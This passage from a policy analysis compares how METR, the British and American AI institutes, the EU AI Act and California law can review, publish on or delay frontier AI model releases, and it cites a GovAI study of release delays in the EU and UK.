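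*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but the company can require redactions. In November, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

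That last right, to report that something important is missing, helps the public judge how far to trust the rest. No similar right is known to exist in the government agreements. When the American institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer objected, officials objected, or the institute had nothing to report.

| | METR at Anthropic | British institute | American institute |
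|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | Internal tools and extensive non-public data | Models, sometimes with safeguards off, if the developer agrees | Models before and after release, frequently with reduced safeguards |
| What it can publish | Its conclusions, with redactions but no veto | Some results, on terms that are not public | No new evaluations since July 2026, on terms that are not public |
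| How it can object | Publicly | Publicly, in principle | Inside the government |
| Whether it can stop a release | No | No | No, though other parts of the government can |

SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the announcement, that METR could not restrain the company because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

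METR works under an agreement and lacks the legal authority of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. The British institute lacks that authority too, as became clear in September, when it had no access to Mythos 5.1. The November review is some evidence of METR's independence, because it was less reassuring about the July models than Anthropic had been, and Anthropic published its own determination only afterwards. But it does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, since an earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold.

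Anthropic's policy requires outside review in one situation. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer must examine the private version (section 3.6). The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Either institute might qualify, but the policy does not require that one be chosen. Reviewers may publish their disagreements and criticise how the company handled the review if they leave out confidential details, but they cannot reverse the two officers' decision.

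The November determination may not trigger this duty, because the rule applies to individual models and Anthropic did not believe Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold.

### Where the law gives a regulator power

The British institute has to ask developers for access to their models, whereas the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers under the AI Act. The fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, and one ground for a fine is failing to make a model available for evaluation, according to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS.

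The developer still makes the first assessment in Europe. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, including Anthropic, must complete a full assessment of systemic risk two weeks before they put a model on the European market, and may release it there only if they judge the risk acceptable. The Commission has legal authority to check that judgement and act if it disagrees, whether or not the company accepts the finding and wherever it is based.

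The Commission's authority depends on the model reaching Europe. CMS thought it unclear whether the Act would apply if a developer blocked its model in the EU but somebody used it to hack European systems. The Act also exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer can therefore stay outside the Commission's reach, at least for a time, by keeping its most dangerous model for itself or for American partners. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in much the same way, for its own reasons.

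California's law is much weaker. Large developers must assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law does not forbid releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. CMS concludes that the release decision remains broadly up to the companies. Under the duties CMS lists, a finding from federal testing by CAISI would not make a release unlawful.

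GovAI notes that the laws in California, New York and the EU build on the companies' safety frameworks. Such laws can require a company to publish and follow its framework, but the company may still decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The EU went further by giving a public authority the power to conduct its own evaluations.

In Britain, no statute requires a developer to give the AI Security Institute a model or to act on its results. The Labour government's 2024 plan to put the institute on a statutory footing has not become law, and the cybersecurity changes planned in October would not require access to models either. The institute can publish a finding, and ministers can complain to the company.

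Anthropic has argued for more outside authority than it currently accepts. In section 1 of its policy, it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control of the overall pace. Such a law could give a testing body the formal power that neither institute has.

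### How much foreign rules have delayed American models

If a foreign government can delay a model by law, developers have a commercial reason to listen to it. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* measures how often this has happened. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses public sources to find the most likely reason for each delay.

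The companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK, relative to the United States. The study cautiously attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. It attributes nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Meta had the highest rates, about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

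The most capable models were rarely late to reach Britain or the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model then ranked first on an index of capabilities. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked first, but European software developers could use the model from the same day as American ones. Delays generally became less common over the period, and in the first five months of 2026 the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

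These figures suggest that a foreign regulator can delay a model in its own market but cannot stop its release elsewhere. A company that cannot satisfy European rules can launch in the United States first and come to Europe later. The British institute has less leverage. It does not enforce data protection law, and no developer is known to have delayed a model because of its findings. British rules on personal data have probably held back more American models than British safety tests have.

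The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The low rate of delay is therefore little evidence that delays will stay rare under the Commission's new powers.

GovAI also noted that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation, citing the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A single letter from Washington took both models away from customers everywhere, while European rules have delayed models in Europe.

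### Whether company silence leaves room for Washington

Since the frameworks give government findings no particular weight, the government with the most leverage will arguably decide how much they count. OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request supports this. The release didn't break OpenAI's rules, because its framework leaves the final decision to the company's leaders, who chose to comply.

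Clearer company frameworks would not have prevented this government pressure. Even if OpenAI had written that no government finding would affect a release, its leaders would still have had to consider what the US government might do next. Nothing in Anthropic's policy could have protected Fable 5 from an export control letter. The gap in the frameworks only meant that the companies had no rule of their own to cite in reply.

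The US government has used its leverage where it saw a threat to national security, but decisions about other risks have stayed with the company and any evaluators it has given access. When Anthropic assessed its progress towards automated research in November, for example, METR gave the outside opinion, and no government is known to have pressed for a particular answer.

The argument is more convincing about access and disclosure. Google promises to inform "appropriate" authorities, which lets it tell the US government alone or both the US and UK governments, and a company under pressure from one government could easily decide to tell only that one. Anthropic may redact a Risk Report to comply with export controls or national security restrictions (section 3.5). An American finding is therefore more likely than a British one to affect a decision without appearing in the published explanation.

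Developers could fix part of this. For each major model, they could state which institutes had tested it, which had asked to and been refused, and where the company disagreed with the results. OpenAI left the institutes' findings out of its 2024 safety document for o1. Anthropic already asks its outside reviewers to explain their disagreements in public, and it could ask the same of government evaluators when their findings are not classified. The US government would keep its leverage, but outsiders could see more often when a company had followed a government's finding over its own.
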